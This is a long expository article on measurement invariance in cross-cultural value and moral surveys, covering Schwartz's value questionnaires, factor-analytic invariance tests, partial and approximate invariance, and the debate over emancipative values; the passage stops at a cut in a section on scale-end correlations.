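# Measurement Invariance of Value Labels and Moral Judgments Across Languages and Cultures

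## Value scores, value labels and what invariance means

A questionnaire, test or other instrument that measures a psychological trait has measurement invariance when people with the same level of the trait get the same expected score, whatever group they belong to. Invariance matters for any comparison between groups, and it is especially hard to achieve when the groups speak different languages and grew up with different moral customs.

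Suppose a survey asks people in two countries how much tradition matters to them, on a scale from 1 to 6, and the average is a fifth of a point higher in the second country. People there may care more about tradition, or they may care exactly as much and the translator of one question may have picked a word that is slightly easier to agree with. We can't tell which from the averages alone.

Researchers encounter this problem with three kinds of data. The oldest is the survey score, which averages a person's answers to several questions to measure a value such as "tradition" or "care". The second is the value label, a category that an annotator or a classifier assigns to a text. If one annotator reads about a man who gave up a job abroad to tend his family's graves and labels the story "tradition", while an annotator from another country labels it "care", it isn't clear whether they disagree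 about the man or about what the labels mean. The newest kind is language models' answers to questionnaires written for people. Researchers give a model the questions, sometimes in several languages, and compare its score with national averages, which assumes that the questions work the same way for the model as for people.

### Two theories behind the scores

Most value scores in this field are based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats values as the goals people need to cope with three universal demands: their biological needs, coordination with others, and the survival of the group. The original theory has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighboring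 values go together (someone who values tradition tends to value conformity too) and opposite values conflict, as pursuing novelty conflicts with keeping up old customs. Researchers can test this order by checking, for example, whether religiosity correlates most positively with tradition and most negatively with hedonism, with the correlations falling steadily from one to the other in both directions around the circle. Schwartz always regarded the boundaries between the ten values as somewhat arbitrary, like the boundaries between colors. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) redrew them to get 19 narrower values, which they tested on 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries.

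Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, starts from moral judgment instead of goals in life. It holds that people everywhere are born prepared to learn a handful of moral concerns, and that cultures build on each to different degrees. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) measures five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered, and how much they agree with moral statements. The 2023 revision, MFQ-2, splits fairness into equality, where everyone gets the same, and proportionality, where people get what they have earned.

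Both theories claim that their categories are recognizable everywhere. That could be true without the scores being comparable, and Schwartz's work on "tradition" helps show why. His Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes a person in a sentence or two and asks how much that person is like the respondent, with six possible answers. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) offered a 21-item version to the European Social Survey, which repeats the same core questions across many countries. Two items measured tradition, one about being satisfied with what you have and the other about religious belief. Schwartz conceded that answers to the two were not highly correlated, but he kept both to cover the breadth of the idea.

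In the pilot study, in Britain and the Netherlands, the religious item then ranked last in importance among all 21 items. Schwartz concluded that religion weighed too heavily as one of only two tradition items (it had been one of four or five in his longer questionnaires), and he proposed a rewording with less religion and more tradition in general. If the pilot wording had stayed, a secular country and a devout one could have been equally attached to their customs but received quite different tradition scores. The 19-value theory changed what tradition covers again by making humility a separate value, whereas the original theory had counted "humble" as part of tradition.

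### The measurement model

To say exactly what has to be the same across countries, psychometricians write down a model of how an answer comes about. They treat the importance of tradition to a person as a latent variable, an unobserved trait that the answers reflect. Each answer is then

answer = intercept + loading × latent variable + error,

or, for person $i$ in country $g$ answering item $j$,

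$$x_{ij} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The loading $\lambda$ gives how strongly answers to the item rise with the latent variable $\eta$. The intercept $\tau$ is the expected answer when the latent variable is zero. The error $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that affected this person's answer, and is assumed to average out. A latent variable has no natural units, so researchers have to choose them. Fischer and Karl (2019) explain in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* that researchers typically do this by setting one loading to 1. Researchers also need a zero point, and often use one group's average.

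Averaging over everybody in country $g$, whose mean on the latent variable is $\mu_g$, gives a mean answer of $\tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\mu_g$. So the gap between countries A and B on one item is

$$(\tau_{jA} - \tau_{jB}) + (\lambda_{jA}\mu_A - \lambda_{jB}\mu_B).$$

A researcher who compares averages wants to know $\mu_A - \mu_B$. The formula also contains four other quantities, which are properties of the question rather than the people. The three standard levels of invariance constrain progressively more of these quantities.

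Configural invariance requires only that the same items group into the same factors in every culture, a factor being a latent variable that several items share. The loadings and intercepts can still differ, so researchers can study a value labeled "tradition" within each country but can't compare the scores between countries. If the tradition items have loadings of 1 in country A and 0.5 in country B, and people in both countries move up by 0.2 on the latent variable with every decade of age, the scores will rise by 0.2 per decade in A and by 0.1 in B. Comparing those scores would wrongly suggest that age matters half as much in B. If the items group differently across cultures, even configural invariance fails. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, an article on a depression questionnaire, concludes that in this case either the groups have different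 constructs or different sets of items measure the same one, and that scale scores are not comparable either way.

Metric invariance adds equal loadings, and with them comparisons of how variables relate to each other. The reason is short. The covariance of an item with some outside variable $y$, such as age or churchgoing, is

$$\mathrm{cov}(x_j, y) = \lambda_j\,\mathrm{cov}(\eta, y),$$

provided that the error has nothing to do with $y$. The intercept is a constant, constants drop out of covariances, and so unequal intercepts do no harm here. They do no harm to comparisons of change either: if each country's intercepts stay put between two survey years, they cancel when one year's average is subtracted from the other's. (Plain correlations need slightly more than equal loadings, because noisier answers in one country will pull its correlations down. Researchers usually get round this by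 estimating the relations between the latent variables themselves.)

Many real comparisons reach only this level. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* (2026) compared a Turkish-speaking and an English-speaking sample and found equal loadings on all its scales but unequal intercepts. It therefore treats the correlations as comparable and advises caution with the averages.

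Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. The gap between the countries' average answers is then $\lambda_j(\mu_A - \mu_B)$, which is zero when the average trait levels are the same and otherwise proportional to the difference between them. At this level, a person's expected answer depends only on their standing on the trait, not on their country, as the definition of measurement invariance requires. A stricter version also makes the error variances equal, but the derivation shows that comparing averages doesn't require this. To test each level, researchers fit the model with and without the equality constraints and check how much worse it fits with them.

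### A gap of 0.2 between identical populations

Suppose a tradition scale has three items, each with a loading of 1 in both country A and country B. The average person values tradition equally in both countries, and we set that level to zero. All the intercepts in A are 4. In B, the translator of the third item chose a word for "customs" that is closer to "good manners", which hardly anybody opposes. That raises the item's intercept by 0.6.

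| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, item 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average answer, item 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average answer, item 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Average on the scale | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The scale averages differ by 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. If the standard deviation of the scale is 0.8, that is a quarter of a standard deviation, even though people in the two countries do not differ on the latent variable. In the national samples from Italy and South Africa that Schwartz reports, only three of the differences between men and women on the ten values had an effect size above 0.25. So one awkward word can produce a gap about as large as the bigger findings in this literature. Larger samples do not remove the error. With 1,000 respondents in each country, the standard error of the gap is about 0.036, so the spurious difference is more than five standard errors from zero, and adding respondents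 would only estimate it more precisely. The error can also hide a real difference. If people in A were 0.2 higher on the latent variable, the two scale averages would be equal.

The rows for single items show that two items agree and the third does not, which the last row conceals. A researcher who sees this will suspect the third item, and will probably be right. But the same averages would also arise if people in B stood 0.6 higher on tradition and the other two items both had intercepts 0.6 too low. The usual reading is preferable because it needs only one faulty item instead of two, so it assumes that most items are sound. On a two-item scale, like the one for tradition in the European Social Survey, neither item would be in the majority if the two disagreed. And if all three intercepts had been 0.2 higher in B, no item would have stood out, and the result would have looked exactly like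 a real difference in values.

The example is invented, but research suggests that translation can cause this kind of problem. Davidov and De Beuckelaer (2010), in *How Harmful are Survey Translations?*, review earlier studies and report that comparisons of several countries with translated surveys rarely reach scalar invariance. One of those studies, of a work-climate survey at a single multinational company, found scalar invariance among Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, among the Dutch-speaking samples and among the German-speaking samples, but not in any comparison that involved more than one language. Davidov and De Beuckelaer then tested the 21 value items on two rounds of the European Social Survey and again found higher levels of invariance between countries that share a language. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that translation reduces invariance, because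 countries that share a language usually also share much of their history and many institutions, and these comparisons can't separate the effects of translation from the effects of that shared background.

Careless translation probably does not explain most of this. For three of his four questionnaires, Schwartz requires a translation and then a back-translation into English by someone who has not seen the original. He comments on about half of the items, and the cycle typically runs three times before he authorizes a version. This procedure is good at catching changes in meaning. It may not catch a word that has the right meaning but that people find 0.6 of a point easier to endorse, because the back-translator may well still translate it as "customs".

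### Construct, method and item bias

Cross-cultural psychologists sort the causes of non-invariance into three types, following a classification by Fons van de Vijver and his collaborators. The model above helps show how each type affects the data.

Construct bias occurs when a trait differs between two cultures or, in the definition given by *Bias in dyslexia screening in a Dutch multicultural population*, when its indicators overlap only in part. For example, the duty of being a good son or daughter may mean affection and regular visits in one country. In another, it may also cover whom you marry, who pays for your parents' old age and who looks after their graves. A questionnaire from the first country will ask about affection and visits, so it will measure only part of what people in the second country mean by the duty. A trait's connotation can also differ between cultures. *Correction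 for measurement error in invariance testing* cites research on perceived control in which the belief that outside forces run one's life had a negative connotation in individualistic cultures and a positive one in collectivistic cultures.

Severe construct bias should show up as a failure of configural invariance, because the items will not group in the same way, but it can go undetected. Items on affection and visits might form a clear factor in both countries, with equal loadings and even equal intercepts. The questionnaire would then pass every invariance test while leaving out most of the duty in one country. *Translation method is validity evidence for construct equivalence*, which concerns a health literacy questionnaire, calls this kind of gap construct underrepresentation. Its example is support from family and community, which may matter in a communal culture but be missing from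 a scale written in a more individualistic one. Statistical tests use only the answers people gave, so they cannot detect topics the questionnaire left out.

Method bias comes from how questions are asked or answered, and it usually affects the whole questionnaire. An interviewer's presence can make people judge adultery more harshly than they would on paper. The classic case is a tendency to agree with any statement. If respondents in one country do this, they will agree with both "compassion is a virtue" and "children should respect authority", and the country will score high on both care and authority. All the intercepts in the model rise by similar amounts, so no single item looks odd and the bias is hard to detect within one scale.

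Schwartz noticed that some people rate nearly every value as highly important while others keep to the middle of the scale. He recommends correcting for this, either by controlling for each person's average answer to all the items or by subtracting that average from every answer. Subtraction removes any constant that a person adds to all answers, but it also changes what the score means. A corrected score for tradition gives its importance relative to the person's other values, so a country where people really do hold all ten values more strongly will no longer look different. Schwartz accepts this because, in his theory, the trade-offs between values are what guide behavior. The correction does very little about a single bad translation. If the three items in the example were part of a 21-item questionnaire, the faulty one would raise a person's overall average by 0.6 / 21, or about 0.03,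 and the corrected gap would still be 0.17.

Item bias, or differential item functioning (DIF), occurs when two groups matched on a trait answer a single item differently. The "good manners" translation is one case. A moral example would be a purity item that praises chastity, in a language where the nearest word applies only to unmarried women. Men and women there who care about purity as much as people elsewhere would still find the statement odd and rate it lower. Fischer and Karl distinguish uniform bias, where the shift is the same at every level of the trait, from non-uniform bias, where the item also discriminates better in one group than in the other. Uniform bias is a difference in intercepts, which prevents researchers from comparing averages. Non-uniform bias involves the loadings, so researchers can't compare relations between variables either.

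These causes can occur together, and each needs a different fix. Researchers can reword or drop a bad item, and they can partly correct for a response habit, but if the construct differs between cultures, they need a different questionnaire or a narrower claim.

### WEIRD samples

The history of the field makes such problems more likely. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced the acronym WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, to describe the populations that psychologists study most. Researchers usually use the term to warn that findings about American undergraduates may not hold for other people. Relying on these students also affects measurement. If researchers pick a questionnaire's items because they work well together among such students, the intercepts, the loadings and the list of topics reflect what those students have in mind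 when they hear "loyalty" or "purity". Collecting data in more countries doesn't undo that. Fischer and Karl observe that psychology has become less WEIRD in recent years, while attention to cultural bias in its instruments has not kept up.

Schwartz's questionnaires are less exposed to this criticism than most. He derived the values from needs that he takes to be universal, and by the time of his proposal to the European Social Survey he had data from 67 countries. Of the traits in the acronym, education seems to cause him the most trouble. Most of those samples were undergraduates or schoolteachers, and people with little schooling found his first, more abstract questionnaire difficult. He designed the PVQ partly for them, and simplified its language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. It worked better than its predecessor, but Schwartz still found that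 a few of the ten values did not separate clearly among Black respondents in a representative South African sample and among 12-year-old girls in Uganda.

Researchers who agree on the mathematics of invariance still disagree about what it implies for comparing cultures. Some hold that nobody should compare two cultures' average scores until a test has shown that the questions work the same way in both. Others reply that failing such a test is often harmless, and that the better check on a national score is whether it correlates as expected with other facts about countries. A third group objects to the questionnaires themselves because their categories came from outside the cultures being studied. This group would start from the moral concepts that each culture already uses.

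## The case for testing invariance before comparing cultures

The survey researchers Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Jan Cieciuch, together with the statistician Bengt Muthén, treat invariance as a precondition for comparing cultures. They argue that without scalar invariance, a ranking of countries on "tradition" may reflect differences in translation, or in how people use a six-point scale, rather than differences in how much they value tradition.

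Rankings are fragile because national averages lie close together. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, report the quartiles of the group averages for each of the 19 values, after subtracting each person's overall average. The middle half of the groups spans about a third of a point for a typical value, but only 0.15 points for personal security. An awkward translation that added 0.2 to a three-item scale, as in the earlier example, could lift a country from the 25th percentile on personal security to above the 75th. Schwartz and Cieciuch publish no country norms because they think norms would mislead without scalar invariance.

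Critics such as Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, regard non-invariance as an arithmetic artifact of closed answer scales and prefer to check scores against other facts about countries. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that such a check already assumes that the scores are comparable. Suppose that people in poorer countries agree more readily with any statement. Their tradition scores will be too high, the scores will correlate with poverty, and a theory that expects poorer countries to be more traditional will look confirmed even if the countries don't differ on tradition. Poortinga and coauthors, in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, support this worry with simulations and earlier research on intelligence and response styles, though they agree that relying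 narrowly on one statistical test can also mislead.

Most researchers still don't test for invariance before comparing cultures. *The maximum likelihood alignment approach to testing for approximate measurement invariance* (Byrne and van de Vijver, 2017) cites a review of the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology* in which only 17% of studies had done so.

### How the test works

The standard method is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, which dates to the statistician Karl Jöreskog's 1971 work. Researchers specify which items reflect which latent variable and set all other loadings to zero. Software then estimates the loadings and error variances that best reproduce the observed covariances between items.

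Three items are too few to test a single value this way within one country. The model estimates three loadings and three error variances from only three variances and three covariances, so it will fit almost any data. Researchers therefore usually put several neighboring values into one model. Schwartz's theory sorts most values into four larger groups that can be used for this: self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), conservation (tradition, conformity and security), self-enhancement (power and achievement) and openness to change (self-direction and stimulation).

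The analysis then goes through four steps:

1. Fit the model in each country separately, to see whether it works there at all.
2. Fit it in all countries at once, with the same items on the same factors but with every loading and intercept free to differ. An acceptable fit supports configural invariance.
3. Force the loadings to be equal across countries. If the fit hardly worsens, the data support metric invariance.
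4. Force the intercepts to be equal as well. If the fit again hardly worsens, the data support scalar invariance.

Average answers first affect model fit at step 4. While the intercepts are free, the model can reproduce any set of averages. Once they are equal across groups, a single latent mean per value has to account for a country's averages on all of that value's items. Schwartz and Cieciuch's self-transcendence model has 18 items and 6 latent variables (the narrower values plus humility), so each group after the first adds 18 averages but only 6 latent means to explain them. The result is 12 restrictions for each of these 48 groups, or 576 in total.

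Researchers measure misfit with a chi-square statistic, which should be about equal to the model's degrees of freedom (the number of restrictions it places on the data) if the model is true. In large samples, even trivial inequalities push chi-square far above that number, so a plain significance test would reject nearly every model. Two indices put the excess on a more useful scale:

$$\mathrm{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}, \qquad \mathrm{RMSEA} = \sqrt{G}\,\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df \cdot N}}.$$

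The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model's excess misfit with that of a baseline model, marked 0, in which no items are correlated. A CFI of 0.95 means that the model removes 95% of the baseline's misfit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) gives the excess per degree of freedom and per respondent, where $N$ is the total sample and $G$ the number of groups. A common standard for an acceptable model is a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.08. For steps 3 and 4, most of the studies below follow the psychologist F. F. Chen, who counts a step as failed if CFI drops by more than 0.01 and RMSEA also rises by more than 0.015. (A third index, SRMR, can stand in for RMSEA here. It summarizes the gaps between the observed correlations and those the model implies.)

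For self-transcendence in the 49 groups, the numbers look like this:

| | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | Excess | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 22,870 | 5,880 | 16,990 | 0.953 | 0.051 |
| Metric | 25,685 | 6,456 | 19,229 | 0.947 | 0.052 |
| Scalar | 51,908 | 7,032 | 44,876 | 0.877 | 0.076 |

Making the loadings equal worsens the fit almost not at all. Making the intercepts equal adds over 25,000 to the excess and lowers CFI by 0.07, seven times the permitted drop. The final RMSEA of 0.076 would still be acceptable by itself, which is why researchers look at the change. But neither index measures the error in any country's average. CFI describes the fit of the whole model, so the same drop could come from one badly translated item in a few countries or from small shifts everywhere.

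### Partial invariance, approximate invariance and the alignment method

Full scalar invariance across many countries is so rare that methodologists have developed weaker versions.

Partial invariance allows some items to have different loadings or intercepts across groups. Researchers free the intercept that damages the fit most, refit the model and repeat until the fit is acceptable. Each value must keep at least two items with equal loadings and intercepts, because the comparison then depends on those items. This assumes those items are sound. If the translations of two items out of three are off by the same amount, the procedure will free the good item. The result also applies only to the latent means the model estimates. A plain average of the answers still includes the faulty items, so it remains biased.

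Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, use Denmark and Spain as an example. After freeing five of the 21 intercepts in the European Social Survey's questionnaire, they could compare the countries on seven values. Spaniards scored 0.91 points higher on security, and Danes scored 0.40 points higher on hedonism. Spaniards also scored 0.10 points higher on tradition and conformity, which the model had merged into one value. That result depends on one tradition item and one conformity item, because the intercepts of the value's other two items were freed.

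Comparisons of this kind don't produce a ranking of countries. Danes and Belgians were also comparable on all seven values, but Belgians and Spaniards were comparable on only five. Each pair of countries may need different items freed, and 20 countries form 190 pairs.

Approximate invariance, which Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov proposed in 2012, replaces exact equality with a prior, a probability distribution for the differences researchers expect. In *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (2014), Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.01 for the differences in loadings and intercepts between countries. Its standard deviation is 0.1, so about 95% of intercept differences should be smaller than 0.2 points. If the differences on three items are independent draws from this distribution, the gap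 between two countries' scale averages will typically be off by 0.1/√3, or about 0.06. An error of that size could swap neighbors in a ranking but would rarely move a country from the bottom to the top.

The method assumes that the differences are small and cancel out on average. If they don't, the model should fit worse. Cieciuch and colleagues assess fit by simulating data from the model and comparing the misfit of the simulated and real data. They accept a model if the 95% interval for the difference in misfit includes zero and at least some simulations fit worse than the real data. The second condition is generous, since about half the simulations would fit worse if the model were perfect. Byrne and van de Vijver add that nobody has established how large the prior variance may be.

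The alignment method (unrelated to AI alignment) starts from the configural model, where every loading and intercept is free to vary across countries. A country's average answers can reflect either its latent mean or its intercepts, and any split between the two fits equally well. The method picks the latent means and variances that minimize the total difference in loadings and intercepts between countries, counting each difference at roughly its square root. This favors a few large differences over many medium ones.

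In the earlier example with three tradition items, the average answers in countries A and B differed by 0, 0 and 0.6. If the latent means are equal, the only intercept difference is 0.6, and its square root is 0.77. If B's latent mean is 0.2 higher, the intercept differences become −0.2, −0.2 and 0.4, and the square roots of their sizes sum to 1.53. The method minimizes this sum, so it sets the means equal and assigns the whole gap to the third item, which is correct here. This only works if most items are close to invariant and a few are far off.

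Byrne and van de Vijver applied the alignment method to answers about family values from 5,482 students in 27 countries. Exact testing had not got past the configural step, where the model had a CFI of 0.869 and needed changes in 108 places. Alignment found equal loadings across all countries for 7 of the 14 items, but equal intercepts for only two, about parents teaching proper behavior and children respecting grandparents. Fewer than 25% of the parameters were unequal, which met a rule of thumb for trusting the means, and Byrne and van de Vijver accepted them. I would trust them less, because alignment does not change the fit of the starting model, and its CFI was below the usual standard.

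### The record of Schwartz's questionnaires

The 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-21) has been part of the European Social Survey since 2002. Davidov and colleagues tested it on 39,596 people in 20 countries. They could distinguish only five to eight of the ten values in each country, because at least two pairs always correlated too highly. They merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, and let four items load on a second value. The resulting seven values reached configural and metric invariance, both with a CFI of 0.91. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI to 0.82, so the questionnaire did not reach scalar invariance.

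Only RMSEA still looked excellent at that point, at 0.02, largely because Amos, the program they used, leaves out the factor √G in the formula above. For 20 countries that factor is about 4.5, and including it would give an RMSEA of roughly 0.09.

Approximate testing allowed wider comparison of some values. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, analyzed 274,447 respondents from the 15 countries that took part in all of the survey's first six rounds. Openness to change and self-enhancement reached approximate invariance in almost every round. Self-transcendence and conservation did so only in subsets of countries, so tradition, which is part of conservation, still could not be compared across all 15.

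Cieciuch and Davidov (2012), in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, examined whether the short questionnaire had too few items. They gave the 40-item version (PVQ-40) to 1,204 students, half in Poland and half in Germany, and repeated the analysis with the 21 items closest to the short version. Full scalar invariance failed for all four groups of values in the longer version. With partial invariance, nine of the ten values were comparable in the longer version and seven in the shorter one.

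The model for conservation needed the most changes. In the longer version, requiring equal intercepts lowered its CFI from 0.914 to 0.760, and Cieciuch and Davidov had to free four of them, for items about behaving properly, being polite, national security and avoiding illness. They had already dropped two tradition items, on modesty and on not asking for more than one has, and merged tradition with conformity, so "tradition" was comparable between Poland and Germany only in this reduced form.

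The next questionnaire, PVQ-5X, came with the 19-value theory. It has three items per value, and each item describes in one sentence what is important to a person, whereas older versions used two sentences. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *The Cross-National Invariance Properties of a New Scale*, tested it in Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, and found full or partial scalar invariance across nearly all the countries for 10 of the 19 values. Only stimulation and self-direction of action (the freedom to determine one's own actions) had full scalar invariance in all eight. Seven values had none in any country: tradition, both kinds of conformity, humility, face (protecting one's public image), achievement and being dependable. Most of these concern custom, restraint and reputation, where people often expect cultures to differ.

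When Cieciuch and colleagues applied the approximate test to the same answers, all 19 values passed, though stimulation, achievement and humility passed only after the researchers raised the prior variance from 0.01 to 0.02. Tradition narrowly passed at 0.01. Its 95% interval ran from −0.6 to 76.6, and one of its items, about maintaining traditional values or beliefs, deviated from the prior in several countries.

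The result for stimulation is odd because it had passed the exact test everywhere and then failed a supposedly easier one. The explanation is probably that the exact test can be passed without exactly equal intercepts. It requires only that the fit indices change by less than the cut-offs, which can happen even when the intercepts differ by more than the prior allows.

The final version, PVQ-RR, has had the hardest test. Schwartz and Cieciuch collected answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups on all inhabited continents, in 32 language versions, between 2017 and 2020. They report the following values of CFI:

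| Values in the model | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence (6 values) | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change (4) | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation (6) | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement (3) | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch conclude that the 16 values in the first three rows reached metric invariance, though the result for openness to change was borderline, with CFI falling by 0.011. Achievement and the two kinds of power, in the last row, failed even at the configural level because their RMSEA was 0.088. After the researchers allowed the errors of two pairs of similarly worded items to correlate, these values passed at the configural level and came near the RMSEA limit at the metric level, although CFI still fell by 0.021 between the two levels. No value reached scalar invariance across the 49 groups. Schwartz and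 Cieciuch did not test for partial scalar invariance, and they expect some values would pass in smaller sets of countries.

Some values also had low reliability, meaning that their three items did not correlate well with each other. Schwartz and Cieciuch set a modest threshold of 0.60 on Cronbach's alpha, the usual index. Humility exceeded it in only 4 of the 49 groups, personal security in 16, achievement in 27, and one form of self-direction (the freedom to cultivate one's own ideas) in 35. The other 15 values exceeded it in at least 41 groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that humility may be impossible to measure with three similar items, because it lies between restraining oneself and putting others first.

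Measurement quality also varied with wealth and development. The self-enhancement model fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Arab Israelis. Its fit, as measured by CFI, correlated at 0.55 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that people who face scarcity distinguish less between kinds of self-interest. If they are right, comparisons of power and achievement between rich and poor countries are among the least secure.

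### Better items or more lenient tests?

The questionnaires, tests and countries all changed across these results, so the move from seven merged values without scalar invariance to 19 separate values that all pass an approximate test may not reflect steady progress. Two comparisons keep most of these factors constant.

In the Polish and German study, the same people answered both sets of items and the researchers used the same criteria, so the improvement from seven comparable values to nine came from the additional items. Adding items can help even if they are no better than the originals, because partial invariance requires two sound items per value, and two are easier to find among four than among two. If every item independently had a 30% chance of an unequal intercept, a value measured with two items would have at least two sound items 49% of the time, compared with 78% for three items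 and 92% for four. Extra items do make a faulty one easier to identify, but a higher pass rate doesn't show that researchers have learned to write items that translate well.

In the eight-country study, the answers stayed the same, so the whole improvement from 10 values to 19 came from using a more lenient test.

There is little sign that the newer items have more equal intercepts. The strict test, which requires equal intercepts, lowered CFI by 0.09 for the PVQ-21 in 20 countries and by between 0.07 and 0.12 for the PVQ-RR in 49 groups. This comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to the PVQ-RR, which was tested across far more diverse groups and languages. The PVQ-5X did better, but in an easier set of eight countries, so its result isn't conclusive either. A fair test would give the old and new questionnaires to the same people, which none of these studies did.

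The newer questionnaires improved in other ways. The PVQ-RR separates nearly all of its 19 values in most groups, whereas the PVQ-21 could not separate all ten of its own. The average reliability of the ten original values rose from 0.57 to 0.76, but a standard formula for lengthening a scale predicts about that much from the added items alone. These gains help researchers study how values correlate with other variables within each country, but they help much less with ranking countries.

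A more lenient test can be as good as a strict one. Nobody believes that 32 translations of a sentence have exactly equal intercepts, so it makes sense to ask whether the differences are small enough to ignore. The answer depends on the comparison. A typical error of 0.06 hardly matters for the Danish-Spanish gap of 0.91 on security, but it matters a good deal for the gap of 0.10 on tradition and conformity. Researchers would need to choose a tolerance suited to the gap they are studying before they see the results. Cieciuch and colleagues instead doubled the variance for the three values that had failed. That is a reasonable way to find out how unequal the items are, but it considerably weakens the claim that all 19 values passed.

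## The case against invariance as a precondition

Much of the opposition to invariance testing grew out of a dispute over one index of emancipative values, the desire for a life free from domination. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel measure these values using answers to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in about 100 countries the same questions. (Researchers have also placed language models on value axes from the same research program.) *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) describes the index's twelve items, which fall into four groups. Autonomy covers whether people want children to learn independence and imagination but not obedience. Choice covers how acceptable they find divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Equality covers whether they reject putting men before women in education, jobs and politics. Voice covers how much priority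 they give to free speech and to having a say in decisions.

Sokolov tested the index in ten cultural zones with data from 2010 to 2014, and it failed even configural invariance. In every zone, at least one item had a negative or negligible loading. The choice items were the only group he found comparable, and they passed a test of approximate invariance across all countries in the survey.

If invariance is a precondition, nobody should rank countries on the full index or use it to explain why some became democracies. Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart rejected that conclusion in 2021. They argued that the index does not measure a hidden trait, that invariance tests fail for arithmetic reasons when countries' averages differ widely, and that the index is worth using because it predicts what it should across countries.

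### A trait or a sum?

Invariance tests use a reflective measurement model, in which a latent variable causes the answers, so answers to its items should correlate. In a formative measure, the components define the quantity. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) gives the example of a survey that adds up how much alcohol people drink. Beer drinkers need not also drink wine for the total to make sense, and it would be odd to discard the total because the two correlate in one country but not in another.

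Welzel and Inglehart read their index this way. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, calls the underlying principle "compositional substitutability". Suppose one country scores 0.8 on choice and 0.2 on autonomy, and another scores the reverse, so both average 0.5. If both mixtures lead to the same outcomes, such as the same level of democracy, Welzel treats them as equivalent.

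Meuleman and colleagues object that the 2021 article gives too little theoretical justification for treating values as sums, and that it ignores how much harder formative measures are to validate. Rudnev, in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, objects that a score of 0.5 could mean tolerance, independence or a moderate amount of both. He also calls the formative logic authoritarian, because researchers declare that a concept exists everywhere and then blame the population when the answers don't correlate. Welzel replies that, by this argument, medicine could not define health. He has a point, since researchers may define an index however they like, but they still have to show that it is fit for its intended use.

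Sokolov imagines that the next round of the survey drops one of the four groups of items. Researchers would probably carry on with the other three and expect much the same results, which suggests that they treat the groups as interchangeable signs of one underlying thing. They wouldn't do this if they treated the score as a sum of separate parts. A survey of drinking that left out spirits, for example, would be wrong about people who drink them.

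Sokolov also has data on whether the components of emancipative values can substitute for one another. Inglehart, Welzel and a colleague built an index of effective democracy, which correlates with emancipative values at 0.83 across countries. The correlation is 0.81 for choice alone and 0.73 for equality, but only 0.58 for voice and 0.57 for autonomy. When Sokolov put voice into a regression with either choice or equality, its effect was no longer significant. Choice and equality alone explained 66.1% of the variation in effective democracy across 60 countries, compared with 68.5% for the full index of emancipative values. With so few countries and such closely related predictors, this doesn't prove that voice has no effect. But if a point of voice could replace a point of choice, voice should have remained a stronger predictor.

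This part of the dispute is about what a value is, which no fit index can resolve. If a value is something in a person that guides behavior, as Schwartz holds, then a person's answers to different questions about it should correlate. If "emancipative values" instead names a standard against which researchers measure whole societies, the answers need not correlate. The choice can also differ between constructs. Sokolov later accepted the second, formative reading for a different measure, in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*. That measure counts authoritarian misunderstandings of democracy, such as the belief that military rule can be an essential part of it, and people who hold one misunderstanding need not hold the others.

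A badly translated question is still a problem under a formative reading. Beer and wine consumption need not correlate to be added into a measure of drinking, but if people in one country count half-liter glasses and people in another count small ones, the totals aren't comparable. Similarly, if one language's version of a survey uses an awkward word for "obedience", a sum of values that includes it isn't comparable with the sums from other languages.

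### Correlations near the end of the scale

Survey respondents cannot agree more strongly than the top option allows. Welzel argues in *Measurement Equivalence?* that correlations between items have less room to vary as a country's average nears either end of the scale, so the items appear only weakly related there.

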